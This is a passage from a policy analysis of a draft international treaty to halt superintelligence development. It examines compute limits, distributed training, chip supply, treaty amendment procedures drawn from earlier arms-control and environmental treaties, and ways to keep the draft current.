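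Scher said in the talk that if AIs did most of the research, inspectors would need to find out whether anyone was using them for AI development, which would be much harder than keeping track of people. Article VII of the MIRI draft may already address this, because it requires operators to switch off chips if inspectors cannot be sure that nobody is using them for prohibited activities. If those activities include the research banned by Article VIII, the draft, read literally, would close any data centre whose models could do such research unless inspectors could see what the models were doing. Countries would then lose the everyday AI services that the agreement promises to preserve.

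Agents could be easier to audit than people in one respect, because their work runs on chips that can keep records. Baker and colleagues argue that verification largely consists of identifying which models, data and code the chips used, so that inspectors can test them confidentially. Ansari's list includes a related method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this is one of the two mechanisms the second rater was more cautious about. Neither method would help with agents running on undeclared chips.

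A new clause would be enough for now. Article VIII already forbids parties to help banned research by providing "controlled tools", but it doesn't define the term. Negotiators could define it to include AI agents capable of such research and require operators to keep logs of what those agents do. If agents did most of the research without supervision, Article IX would need a new design based on those logs, and the agreement would again depend on checking inference.

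### One site for a large run

The MIRI draft's monitoring rule applies even to a run that someone splits among small sites, because chips that work on a task together count as one cluster wherever they are. Whether a large run happens in one place does matter for detection, because satellites and electricity records are good at finding large buildings.

Most developers still prefer to train models in one building or a few, where chips can exchange data quickly. Meta trained its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in one or two data centres, while Google used several for Gemini, according to Scher and Thiergart. They see no fundamental reason for developers to stay with a few sites. Newer training methods need much less communication between groups of chips, and companies including Google are still improving them.

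*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, a developer spreads a run across several clusters, while in decentralised training, members of a community contribute their own computing power. Both make runs harder to detect and stop, but they would probably cause different problems for an agreement. Inspectors who find one site of a distributed run can still trace the developer, whereas a community project may have no single operator whom a government could order to stop.

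Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that the MIRI draft's original cluster limit would not by itself rule out distributed training runs above the ban. Rahman recommends adding a memory limit, along with whistleblowing, chip tracking and financial investigation. MIRI has since added the memory limit to the draft's definition of a cluster, so negotiators have a specific figure to use. The new limit makes evasion harder, but inspectors still can't rely on looking for one large building.

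*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the single-site assumption increasingly fragile, but says it is unclear whether training with little communication can keep up with the most advanced models. Kryś and colleagues also stress that export controls remain useful, since a developer needs the chips however it arranges them. Doubts about low-communication training matter little for a ban as low as MIRI's, though, because a method could lag far behind the leading companies and still be good enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

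Slowing the connections between chips, as Article VII allows, depends more heavily on how AI is built, because it works only while training needs faster connections than inference does. Scher and colleagues attribute that difference to the algorithms of 2025, and Scher asked in the talk whether the method would survive better distributed training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that reinforcement learning, now the main way to teach models long reasoning, needs fewer updates between devices. If the difference disappeared, no connection speed would block training while still allowing inference, and inspectors would have to rely on other methods in Article VII, such as rerunning samples of declared work.

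*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* limit how fast a group of chips may compute. A treaty based on these proposals will need a clause that counts chips working together as one group, as the MIRI draft does. Otherwise a developer could nominally meet the limit by dividing a data centre into parts.

### A few chip suppliers

Article VI of the MIRI draft would require AI chips to be monitored from the factory onwards, which is practical only if few factories make them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants could run. In the talk, Scher estimated that about three factories made all the main processors for AI chips, but called the number speculative.

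The concentration seems to have lasted into 2026, at least in chip design. Nvidia had $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the three months to late July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Revenue doesn't measure market share, and some of Nvidia's competitors grew too, but sales on that scale don't suggest that buyers have found many other suppliers.

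China is the exception. Nvidia assumes no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Chinese developers can still use chips they already own, smuggled chips or computing rented abroad, but the lack of legal sales gives them a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. Scher and colleagues already list one Chinese system, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, as an example of a covered cluster.

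If the concentration had held everywhere, inspectors could have learned most of what they needed in Taiwan and South Korea. With a separate Chinese supply chain, American officials would need regular access to factories in China that Beijing regards as strategically important. Article VI gives them a legal basis, because it covers every factory that makes or might make AI chips, and it requires production to stop where monitoring isn't feasible. It also allows the Executive Council to cap yearly production, but only with China's agreement. A halt would probably be hardest to enforce at a Chinese factory.

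The wording of Article VI therefore does not need to change yet, although the unwritten annex on factories should list Chinese plants from the start. Until manufacturing spreads much more widely, each new supplier will add sites to inspect without changing the inspection method.

A more serious failure would come from AI that doesn't need specialised chips. Compression, which Ansari discusses, could make this possible, as could a new approach that uses far less computing. Article VI limits sales of other advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, and Article II defines "advanced" broadly enough to include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. But the agreement doesn't restrict those sales within or between member countries. If a dangerous model could run on a laptop, tracking AI chips would no longer contain it, and governments would have to rely on defences such as more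 secure computer systems. Scher and colleagues support that work but don't think it would be enough, because attackers could use a new ability before anyone had finished protecting against it.

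## How can a treaty change its technical terms after signature?

Lowering a limit or adding a rule on inference means changing a text that governments have already approved. The usual method is an amendment, which each state must ratify. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise, so two members could have different limits on the same kind of AI. Earlier treaties include several faster ways to change their terms.

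### Banning a purpose

Some treaties need few changes because they ban a purpose instead of a list of things. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't list specific germs. Biologists made the first genetically engineered bacteria a year later, and in 1986 the parties confirmed that the ban covered artificial agents as well as natural ones, without having to amend the treaty or ratify anything.

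The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers substances that its drafters did not know about. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations, explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, even if the Convention's annexes do not list it.

A purpose is hard to inspect, however. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party. Article I of the MIRI draft bans developing ASI "by any means", so a new design would not escape it. But Scher and colleagues also want to stop people from building ASI by accident, which a ban on a purpose does little to prevent. The draft therefore also needs numerical limits, which go out of date.

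### Changing an annex

Listing a chemical still matters, because the Annex on Chemicals determines much of what governments must declare and inspectors may check. In March 2018 somebody tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury led to a death. The Convention already banned this use, but the annex did not list the chemical.

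Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows two kinds of change. A formal amendment must win the votes of a majority of all members, with none against, and then be ratified by every state that voted for it. A technical change to an annex needs no ratification and, if uncontested, takes about a year. The Convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), evaluates the proposal, and its executive council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the council recommends the change and no member objects in the next 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the agency announces its approval.

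The Novichok listing took longer. It was the first change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals since the treaty took effect in 1997. The dates come from OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and a later guidance note, OPCW (2020).

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose the listing | 0 |
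| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General circulates an evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The executive council recommends adoption, and one member later objects | 90 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all members adopts the change | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect for everyone | 600 |

The objection delayed the proposal by about eight months, because it had to wait for the members' next conference. Russia dropped its opposition to the listing after the other members accepted its proposal to list further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus.

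A change that binds every member may still take longer to enter each country's own law. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* gives 5 February 2021 as the date the listing took effect for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date.

### Adjustments that bind everyone

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 2(9) lets the parties make deeper cuts in substances the protocol already controls, or revise the figures for how much damage each substance does. They must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that considers it and try to agree by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the other countries taking part. The decision binds every party without ratification, normally six months after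 official notice.

In March 2007 the United States proposed ending the use of one group of these chemicals, the HCFCs, ten years sooner, according to the EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*. In September the parties agreed to speed up the phase-out, and the new schedule bound all of them from 14 May 2008, according to the environmental news service IISD (2008). The change took fourteen months from proposal to effect. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that an earlier set of adjustments took effect eight months after adoption, with the official UN notice sent out two months after adoption.

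Adjustments cannot add a substance to the Montreal Protocol. In London in 1990 the parties tightened the existing schedules by adjustment, but they needed an amendment to bring in ten more CFCs and two other chemicals. As the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–20 November 2008* (2008) explains, amendments must wait for enough parties to ratify them, while adjustments take effect automatically. An amendment the parties agreed in Beijing in 1999 took effect only in 2002.

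An AI treaty with the same division could correct an outdated number quickly, but fixing a failed assumption would usually require the slower route. Lowering the cap on training compute would be like cutting production of a listed chemical, while introducing controls on inference would be more like adding a new chemical to the list.

### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, treats silence as acceptance. Its 1960 convention on safety at sea required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted ever took effect. The 1974 convention reversed the rule for most technical amendments, which now take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping. Governments normally have two years to object, though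 they can agree to shorten this to one, and the amendment takes effect six months after that period ends. A state that objects is not bound by the amendment.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, IMO members used this rule to introduce a security code for ships and ports. The IMO called for a review of its security measures in November 2001, members adopted the code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. The step from adoption to taking effect was close to the eighteen-month minimum, but the whole process took more than two and a half years.

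An AI agreement might copy the threshold for objections but measure computing capacity instead of tonnage. However, the United States and China each own so much of the world's computing capacity that either might be able to block a change alone. The right to opt out would be a bigger problem for a ban on ASI, because a state that objected to a lower limit could keep training above it.

### A promise to talk

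The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the interceptors, launchers and radars that each country could use to shoot down missiles. Its negotiators knew that new technology might replace these, so they added a supplementary text, Agreed Statement D. It provided that if defences "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

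In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence, which came to include lasers and other weapons in space. Two years later his administration argued that the treaty let each side develop and test such systems, and that Statement D required agreement only before either side deployed them. Under the much stricter traditional reading, Article V banned the development and testing of any space-based defence, and Statement D dealt only with new technology at the fixed land sites that the treaty allowed. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the records of the negotiations and of the Senate's approval, and rejected the administration's reading in 1987. The Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

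No limits on the new technology ever took effect under the statement, so the time from proposal to effect can't be measured. A promise to talk doesn't settle what states may do during the talks, and the state that leads in the new technology gains from long talks. The compute-cap treaty's yearly conference has the same weakness.

### The MIRI draft's thirty-day rule

The MIRI draft lets its Director-General immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either founding member can refuse approval.

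The change might not last even thirty days. Another paragraph of Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, so a member could claim the right to cancel the change on the first day. The article also doesn't stop the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. Negotiators could resolve both points with one sentence that protects the change for thirty days and forbids repeating it without new evidence.

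The draft contradicts itself on ordinary changes. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" them, which suggests that they take effect only if the Council agrees. Under Article XIV the body "may change" definitions and methods, subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change stands if the Council does not act. Changes would take effect faster under the second reading whenever a government was slow to answer, and that reading is closer to the procedures in the chemical and shipping treaties.

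An emergency change to the size of a covered cluster would be difficult to carry out. Scher and colleagues expect that the limit might have to fall from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents. Article V allows 120 days for moving chips into declared facilities, but that period runs from the start of the agreement, so an owner of ten H100s would have no grace period if the limit fell in a later year. Moving the chips normally requires the technical body's approval and 14 days' notice, and the notice would use up almost half of the thirty days before the rule could lapse. Owners would have good reason to wait to see whether it did.

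The draft can be formally amended much faster than any of the earlier treaties. The Council must send the proposed text to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Other parties neither vote nor ratify. The United States and China could therefore add controls on inference within days if both wanted them. Review conferences, held every three years, can assess the agreement but have no stated power to change it. Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter.

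### The compute-cap treaty and the EU

Miotti's compute-cap treaty sets its thresholds only "initially", which implies that they can change without a formal amendment, but it leaves the changes to an agency that its members have yet to create. If the yearly conference tried to change a threshold by majority vote before that agency existed, a state that disagreed could object that it had never accepted such a procedure. The safest route would be a new agreement under the ordinary law of treaties, which would bind only the states that joined it.

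Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It does so through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, let it make on their behalf. Either body can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by three more. No single country can block it, because an objection in the Council needs a qualified majority. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

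The Commission can also make up for an outdated threshold by designating a model as a systemic risk even if it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on other evidence such as its abilities and number of users. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. A treaty could use the same method for models that inspectors have tested, which would make the exact threshold matter less. The method would not help with models trained in secret or with small runs that nobody has to report.

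### Each procedure against the drift

The longer a procedure takes, the further a limit drifts before it is corrected. The table uses the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, 3× and 10× a year. For the EU, it counts only the objection period, because the Commission has no deadline for preparing a proposal.

| Procedure | Time to take effect | Drift at 3× a year | Drift at 10× a year |
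| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI emergency change | Same day | None | None |
| EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| Chemical annex, no objection | About 12 months | 3 times | 10 times |
| Ozone adjustment of 2007 | 14 months | 3.6 times | 15 times |
| Shipping security code, from adoption | 18.6 months | 5.5 times | 36 times |
| Novichok listing | 20 months | 6 times | 44 times |

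Suppose governments found the 10²⁴ FLOP ban exactly right on the day they began the procedure to change it. If the change took as long as the Novichok listing and progress ran at 10× a year, they would have to adopt a limit of about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP for it to be right on the day it took effect. Drafters could allow for this by scheduling cuts in advance, as the ozone treaty does with its phase-out dates. A treaty could lower the cap every six months and let the parties adjust the schedule when the technical body's tests showed a different rate of progress. Even a fourteen-month procedure might then be fast enough if progress were steady.

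The emergency power would be most useful after a sudden discovery. If someone published a method that cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, as the transformer did, a ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ to keep its original effect. The Director-General could order that at once, whereas no ordinary procedure could do so before developers began using the method.

If one founding member then refused to approve the change, the old limit would return on day 31. But every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If Beijing rejected a lower limit, American inspectors could still refuse any run that would have exceeded it, including runs in China. Each founding member could therefore informally enforce a stricter limit than the treaty contains.

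The lapse would matter much more below 10²² FLOP, where no inspector is present, and for clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. If a new method made runs of that size dangerous, or a field of research became dangerous, either founding member could prevent any lasting control by rejecting the change.

One solution would be to reverse the default, so that a tighter limit stayed in force until the Council agreed to relax it. The UN's 1961 drug treaty has a similar rule. A UN commission's decision to control a new drug binds each party on the day it receives notice, and the control continues during any review that a party requests within 90 days. With a Council that decides by consensus, however, one founding member could keep a mistaken emergency limit in place indefinitely. A compromise would be to let the tighter limit last six months if at least one founding member supported it, and require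 the consent of both founding members after that.

### What states would agree to ratify

Governments have often accepted procedures that bind them to treaty changes without a new ratification. The ozone, chemical and shipping treaties all have such procedures and nearly universal membership. The procedures are easier to accept because they cover only technical subjects and give each state a vote or at least a chance to object. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the procedures for challenge inspections from its fast process, so members cannot use a technical change to rewrite one of its most intrusive rules.

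The US Congress wrote the ozone treaty's adjustments into the Clean Air Act's definition of the treaty, which made it easier for regulators to apply them. In 2006, however, a federal appeals court declined to treat another kind of decision by the treaty's parties as binding American law. It saw serious constitutional problems in giving an international body such power. A law carrying out an AI agreement should therefore specify in advance which numbers may change and who may change them.

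The Senate may also want control over later changes in meaning. After the dispute about missile defence, it approved the 1987 missile treaty on the condition that no president could adopt an interpretation different from the one the Senate had shared when it consented, unless the Senate agreed. Senators might ask for a similar condition on Article VIII of the MIRI draft, which lets the technical body redefine restricted research. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes should worry them less, because no such change could last longer without American approval, unless the Director-General could keep reissuing it.

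Other countries would have stronger objections. By ratifying the MIRI draft, India or Brazil would accept in advance any amendment that the United States and China agreed on, with no vote and no right to object. Leaving would take a year, and the country would lose its large chip clusters. None of the other treaties described here lets two members rewrite the whole text for everyone else.

Negotiators could let the Council change only the treaty's numbers, within a range that every legislature had approved at ratification. A range of 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP for the ban's threshold would last about two years if progress were 10× a year, and about four if it were 3×. Amendments that created new duties could require a vote of all parties, with separate majorities for the two founding members and for the rest. Legislatures might also accept broader powers that expired unless governments renewed them.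 Finke notes, for example, that START I was to last 15 years, with the option of a five-year extension.

If one of a treaty's assumptions fails, the most likely change is a new duty, and ratification could delay it by years. Parties could apply an amendment provisionally from the day they voted for it, and it would lapse for any state whose legislature later rejected it. Provisional rules can work for a long time. For example, governments applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for more than four decades. A lapse would do more harm in an AI agreement than in a trade agreement, because a developer could begin a large training run the day after its country's legislature rejected the amendment.

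## How can a draft be kept current before anyone signs it?

Amendment procedures work only once a treaty is in force. Until then, a draft changes only if its writers or their successors revise it. MIRI has updated its draft several times, though not consistently. Most of the other drafters seem not to have revised theirs.

### The AI drafts since publication

Scher presented an early version of the MIRI draft in 2025, before the book came out, and told the audience that its content might change, which it did. The version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), sets the same limits on training and on groups of chips as the November report, but its institutions are very different.

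| Matter | Web text | November 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Council | 15 members, usually deciding by majority | The United States and China, deciding by consensus |
| Other parties | One vote each in a yearly conference | No vote |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, unless it asks for more time | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
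| Emergency changes after 30 days | Stay if a majority of the council agrees | End if either founding member objects |
| Annexes | The conference adopts and revises them | No procedure |
| Budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |

The November version added the list of approved training techniques but lost some useful wording. It no longer specifies who writes the annexes, as the web text does. It also omits Article VIII from the list of articles whose technical definitions the technical body may propose to change. That omission is new, so it is probably an editing slip.

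Scher and colleagues described their report as ongoing work and invited readers to improve it. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit to the definition of a covered chip cluster, but its own summary of the agreement a month later gave only the old limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 leaves out the appendices, which contain all fifteen articles. A negotiator who wants the current text has to take the articles from the November report and the definition of a cluster from a blog post.

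The training limits haven't changed in any of these versions, although MIRI has doubts about a premise behind them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. The team used an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, but added that newer data showed a much faster fall. If it fell tenfold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years achieve what 10²⁶ FLOP achieved at the start. The team says it isn't tied to its numbers, but it hasn't published replacements.

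The compute-cap treaty has fared worse. Miotti's co-author Wasil asked for follow-up work to strengthen the text and describe the limits in more detail, but no revised treaty seems to have followed. Miotti's later *A Narrow Path* doesn't replace the 2023 articles, because it is written in prose rather than as treaty articles. Aguirre's revision of his own proposal is also in prose.

### A model treaty that governments mostly set aside

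In 1997, lawyers, scientists and doctors from several disarmament groups published a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. It would have banned nuclear weapons, set up an agency to check compliance, and required nuclear-armed states to dismantle their arsenals in five phases. Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations that year. The drafters published a revised version in 2007 to reflect technical, legal and political changes since then, and Costa Rica and Malaysia had it circulated to UN members. In 2008, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon recommended it as a starting point for talks.

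When governments did negotiate a ban in 2017, a Costa Rican diplomat chaired the conference, but the resulting Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons used little of the model's detail. No nuclear-armed state took part, so the negotiators could not agree a dismantling schedule with the states that would have to carry it out. They wrote a much shorter treaty and left the supervision of any future dismantling to an international authority that the parties would choose later. The treaty's list of banned activities resembles the model's, but it also resembles those in earlier weapons treaties, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

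Revising the model kept the idea of a full treaty in circulation, and several governments were willing to sponsor it. But its drafters prepared for talks among nuclear powers, and the talks that took place were among other countries. The MIRI draft runs a similar risk because it now has a complete set of institutions only for an agreement led by Washington and Beijing.

### A shared text with trial inspections

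Negotiators in Geneva spent years updating the draft Chemical Weapons Convention before anyone signed it. From 1984, they kept it as a single "rolling text". Square brackets marked wording they hadn't agreed on, and footnotes recorded some governments' objections. A diplomat who joined the talks years later could therefore see what was still in dispute.

From the late 1980s, governments on both sides of the Cold War also held trial inspections at their own chemical plants. Britain practised challenge inspections at its own military sites, where officials were most worried about exposing secrets. The exercises helped develop "managed access", under which the host may cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter but must find another way to answer their questions. Managed access became part of the Convention, and inspected states can now use it to protect installations unrelated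 to chemical weapons.

In March 1992, when the negotiating text still had many brackets, Australia offered a complete draft with compromises on the open points. The negotiators finished the Convention that September. Australia could write a clean text quickly because eight years of work had already shown where the disagreements were.

### Testing a network before the treaty

The third precedent had no treaty text. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share earthquake records to detect underground nuclear tests. Its mandate excluded the political question of whether a test ban was a good idea, so American scientists kept taking part in the 1980s, when their government opposed negotiating a ban.

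The group ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, more than thirty countries exchanged measurements. In the second, in 1991, four data centres processed fuller recordings in parallel, which proved cumbersome. The third, which began in 1995, used a single centre. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had opened in 1994, and the diplomats adopted much of this design, with one international data centre and a network that includes 170 seismic stations.

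The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, because some of the countries whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Technical preparation gave governments a working system they could use while the political dispute remained unsettled.

### A method for keeping a draft current

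These cases suggest several habits that the AI drafters could adopt.

Each number in a draft should have the assumption behind it, and the date of that assumption, written beside it. The commentary on Article IV of MIRI's draft already ties the FLOP limits to the algorithms of mid-2025, but the fuller reasoning is in a separate post that someone reading the articles might miss. A margin note could record why the drafters chose the figure, which estimate they relied on, and when they last checked it. A negotiator could then see that the team chose the 10²⁴ limit for an agreement taking effect within one to two years.

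Where possible, a formula or a reference model should replace a fixed figure. MIRI explains why nobody can calculate the right limit directly. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's errors on text fall as training grows, but they hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, and fewer errors on text don't translate neatly into real abilities. A reference model avoids part of this problem. The draft's ban starts at about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, so the article could set the limit at a third of the least computing known to produce a model that matches DeepSeek-V3 on an agreed set of tests. The testers would have to keep the questions secret, or developers could train models to answer them. They would also miss any better method that a developer hid.

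The draft needs a review schedule and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. Every six months seems reasonable at current rates of progress. An earlier review might follow if somebody trains a large model over ordinary internet connections, or if an existing model is found to do most AI research unaided. The reviewers should publish a dated notice even when they change nothing, so that readers know the draft hasn't been abandoned.

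Drafters should also keep alternative clauses. MIRI has drafted two sets of institutions, one for a broad treaty and one led by two powers, but it replaced the first with the second. Keeping both up to date would have helped avoid the problem the nuclear model had in 2017. Finke shows how to label alternatives with the conditions that favour them. Finke puts accuracy first when choosing how an AI agreement should be relaxed, partly on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would care more about sovereignty and easy verification, and an expiry date might suit them better than a council of experts.

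Even the question put to the expert council would need alternative wordings. Governments could ask how likely a catastrophe is over the next 25 years, or whether researchers have solved a list of named safety problems. Finke thinks governments might reject the first question because they could weigh the risks differently from the experts. The second is easier to answer, but it would help only if the list contained the right problems.

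Trial inspections would test what can't be settled on paper, such as how long it takes to count the chips in a building. Someone also has to be responsible for all this work, with at least a treaty lawyer, an engineer who follows AI training, and a budget for the trials. MIRI is the obvious candidate, since it knows the text best. But it wants a halt that could last decades, and a government considering something milder might distrust its numbers. A separate technical group with a narrow mandate, like the seismologists', could measure algorithmic progress and run inspections without taking a position on the halt. MIRI and others could then use its results in their own texts.

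### Article V as a worked example

Article V of the MIRI draft requires every covered chip cluster to be in a declared facility. It is a good test of the method because MIRI has already revised the article's central definition once. The first step is to list the article's main figures and the assumptions behind them.

| Figure | Assumption and date | Event that should force a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
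| 16 H100-equivalents | They cost about $500,000, so individuals rarely own them, and they need two years to reach the training ban (2025) | The training ban changes, or the price falls sharply |
| 1,280 GB of memory | It makes secret training across many small sites much more expensive (April 2026) | New methods make such training cheaper |
| 25 gigabits a second between machines | Connections outside data centres are slower (2025) | Homes and offices begin to use faster ones |
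| 120 days to move the chips | Declared data centres have room for them (2025) | A trial takes longer, or owners have to construct new buildings |

MIRI revised its draft in April after checking one of these assumptions, that ordinary internet connections were too slow for serious training. A MIRI researcher's review and simulation suggested that an evader could succeed with thousands of chips at many small sites, and inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network.

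Memory matters because some chips have a lot of it for their speed. The older Nvidia A100 has up to 80 GB, the same as an H100, but is only about a third as fast. Under the original rule, an evader could keep about 50 A100s at one site without declaring them, and the memory limit reduces that to 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The note beside the figure should say that these estimates extrapolate from small experiments to a scale nobody has tried.

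The next step is to replace the 16 with a formula. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, one H100 performs about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP in two years. If *T* is the training ban in FLOP, the largest group of chips that would need two years to reach it is

*T* ÷ (6.2 × 10²²).

With a ban of 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives 16 chips. The paragraph might then read:

> The size limit for an undeclared group of AI chips is the number of H100-equivalents that would need 730 days to reach the threshold for the training ban in Article IV. The Coalition Technical Body recalculates this limit every six months. If it falls below four, the Executive Council must choose one of the alternatives in the annex.

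The formula also makes explicit a choice that is only implicit in the fixed number, namely how long governments would have to find an illegal cluster before it finished a banned run. That time is in effect two years. If governments were confident of finding a cluster within one year, they could double the limit. The table shows both versions. The second and third rows lower the ban to the level it would need today to match its effect in August 2025.

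| Assumed progress since August 2025 | Training ban | Chips allowed, two years to find them | Chips allowed, one year to find them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | 32 |
| 3× a year | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4 | 9 |
| 10× a year | 6.8 × 10²² | 1 | 2 |

In the last row the formula no longer gives a usable limit. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so a limit of one H100 could cover the machines in a school's computer room. The draft assumes that governments can control dangerous training without regulating ordinary computers. That would no longer be true, and recalculating the limit wouldn't help. The sample paragraph therefore stops at a limit of four and sends the decision to the Council. The annex might offer a choice between a higher limit backed by stricter research rules and a low limit that exempts computers without specialised AI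 chips.

The last step is a trial, for which two universities in different countries could volunteer. MIRI notes that 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so the trial wouldn't expose military secrets. Each university would compile the register that Article V requires, and visiting inspectors would check the chips against purchase records. The hosts could hide a few chips in another building to see whether the inspectors noticed. The trial would produce a tested form for the register and a first measurement of how long the work takes, but it wouldn't show whether inspectors could catch a hostile government.

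### Upkeep during a staged agreement

The staged route in Appendix C of the MIRI draft would let governments do this kind of testing themselves several times before binding limits took effect in the fourth stage. Limited declarations about chips in the first stage would test the register, and yearly reports in the second would add the location and capacity of data centres. Other countries could later use the same reporting forms. The third stage would test the methods for checking how chips are used.

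Each stage would replace guesses in the draft with evidence. For example, officials would learn from the second-stage reports how much computing new models took, which outsiders now have to estimate. The fifth stage is for solving the safety and social problems that stand in the way of superintelligence, and the sixth is for developing it safely. Under Appendix C, governments would also adapt the agreement during the fifth stage as technology and politics change.

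The route has no timetable, and nothing restricts research until the fourth stage. If the first three stages took three years and algorithms improved 10× a year, 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what took 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. To keep the original effect of a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would have to lower the limit to 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level where the draft begins monitoring.

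The If Anyone Builds It text advises against starting with smaller steps that let AI development continue, because its writers think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The November report is more open to a staged approach, which would allow some action before governments accept the whole agreement. The two positions are easier to reconcile if governments start with the parts that go out of date slowly. Chip registers, reporting forms and inspection procedures would still be useful after three years. The technical group could wait until the day of signature to calculate the numbers from the formulas.

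### Would negotiators throw the work away?

Critics of this upkeep could point out that negotiators rewrite whatever text they receive. Governments want wording that their own lawyers have approved, and outsiders can't write a compromise between rivals in advance. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the parties to redraft the agreement they drafted. The nuclear model supports the critics, because its drafters revised a detailed treaty that the 2017 conference then mostly ignored.

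The other two precedents suggest that tested methods last better than wording. Managed access survived the final negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the seismologists' design became the core of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Diplomats had good reason to keep both, because replacing them would have meant repeating years of trials. A definition that inspectors have tested has the same advantage over an untested one.

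But governments sent the people who ran those trials, whereas campaigners wrote the nuclear model. The methods may have survived because officials already knew and trusted them, and testing by a think tank wouldn't have that effect. The reply to the critics is much stronger if government laboratories or inspectors take part in the trials, even as observers. This also suggests that the keeper of an AI draft with a small budget should spend most of it on definitions, measurements and inspections. Council seats and voting rules will change in the first week of talks, so two or three versions of those are enough.

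AI also changes faster than the subjects of those earlier trials. An underground explosion produces the same kinds of waves as it did in 1976, so the seismologists' early results stayed useful for decades. Counting chips in a building should still work in five years, but software that recognises training from a data centre's power use may need retesting whenever developers change how they train.
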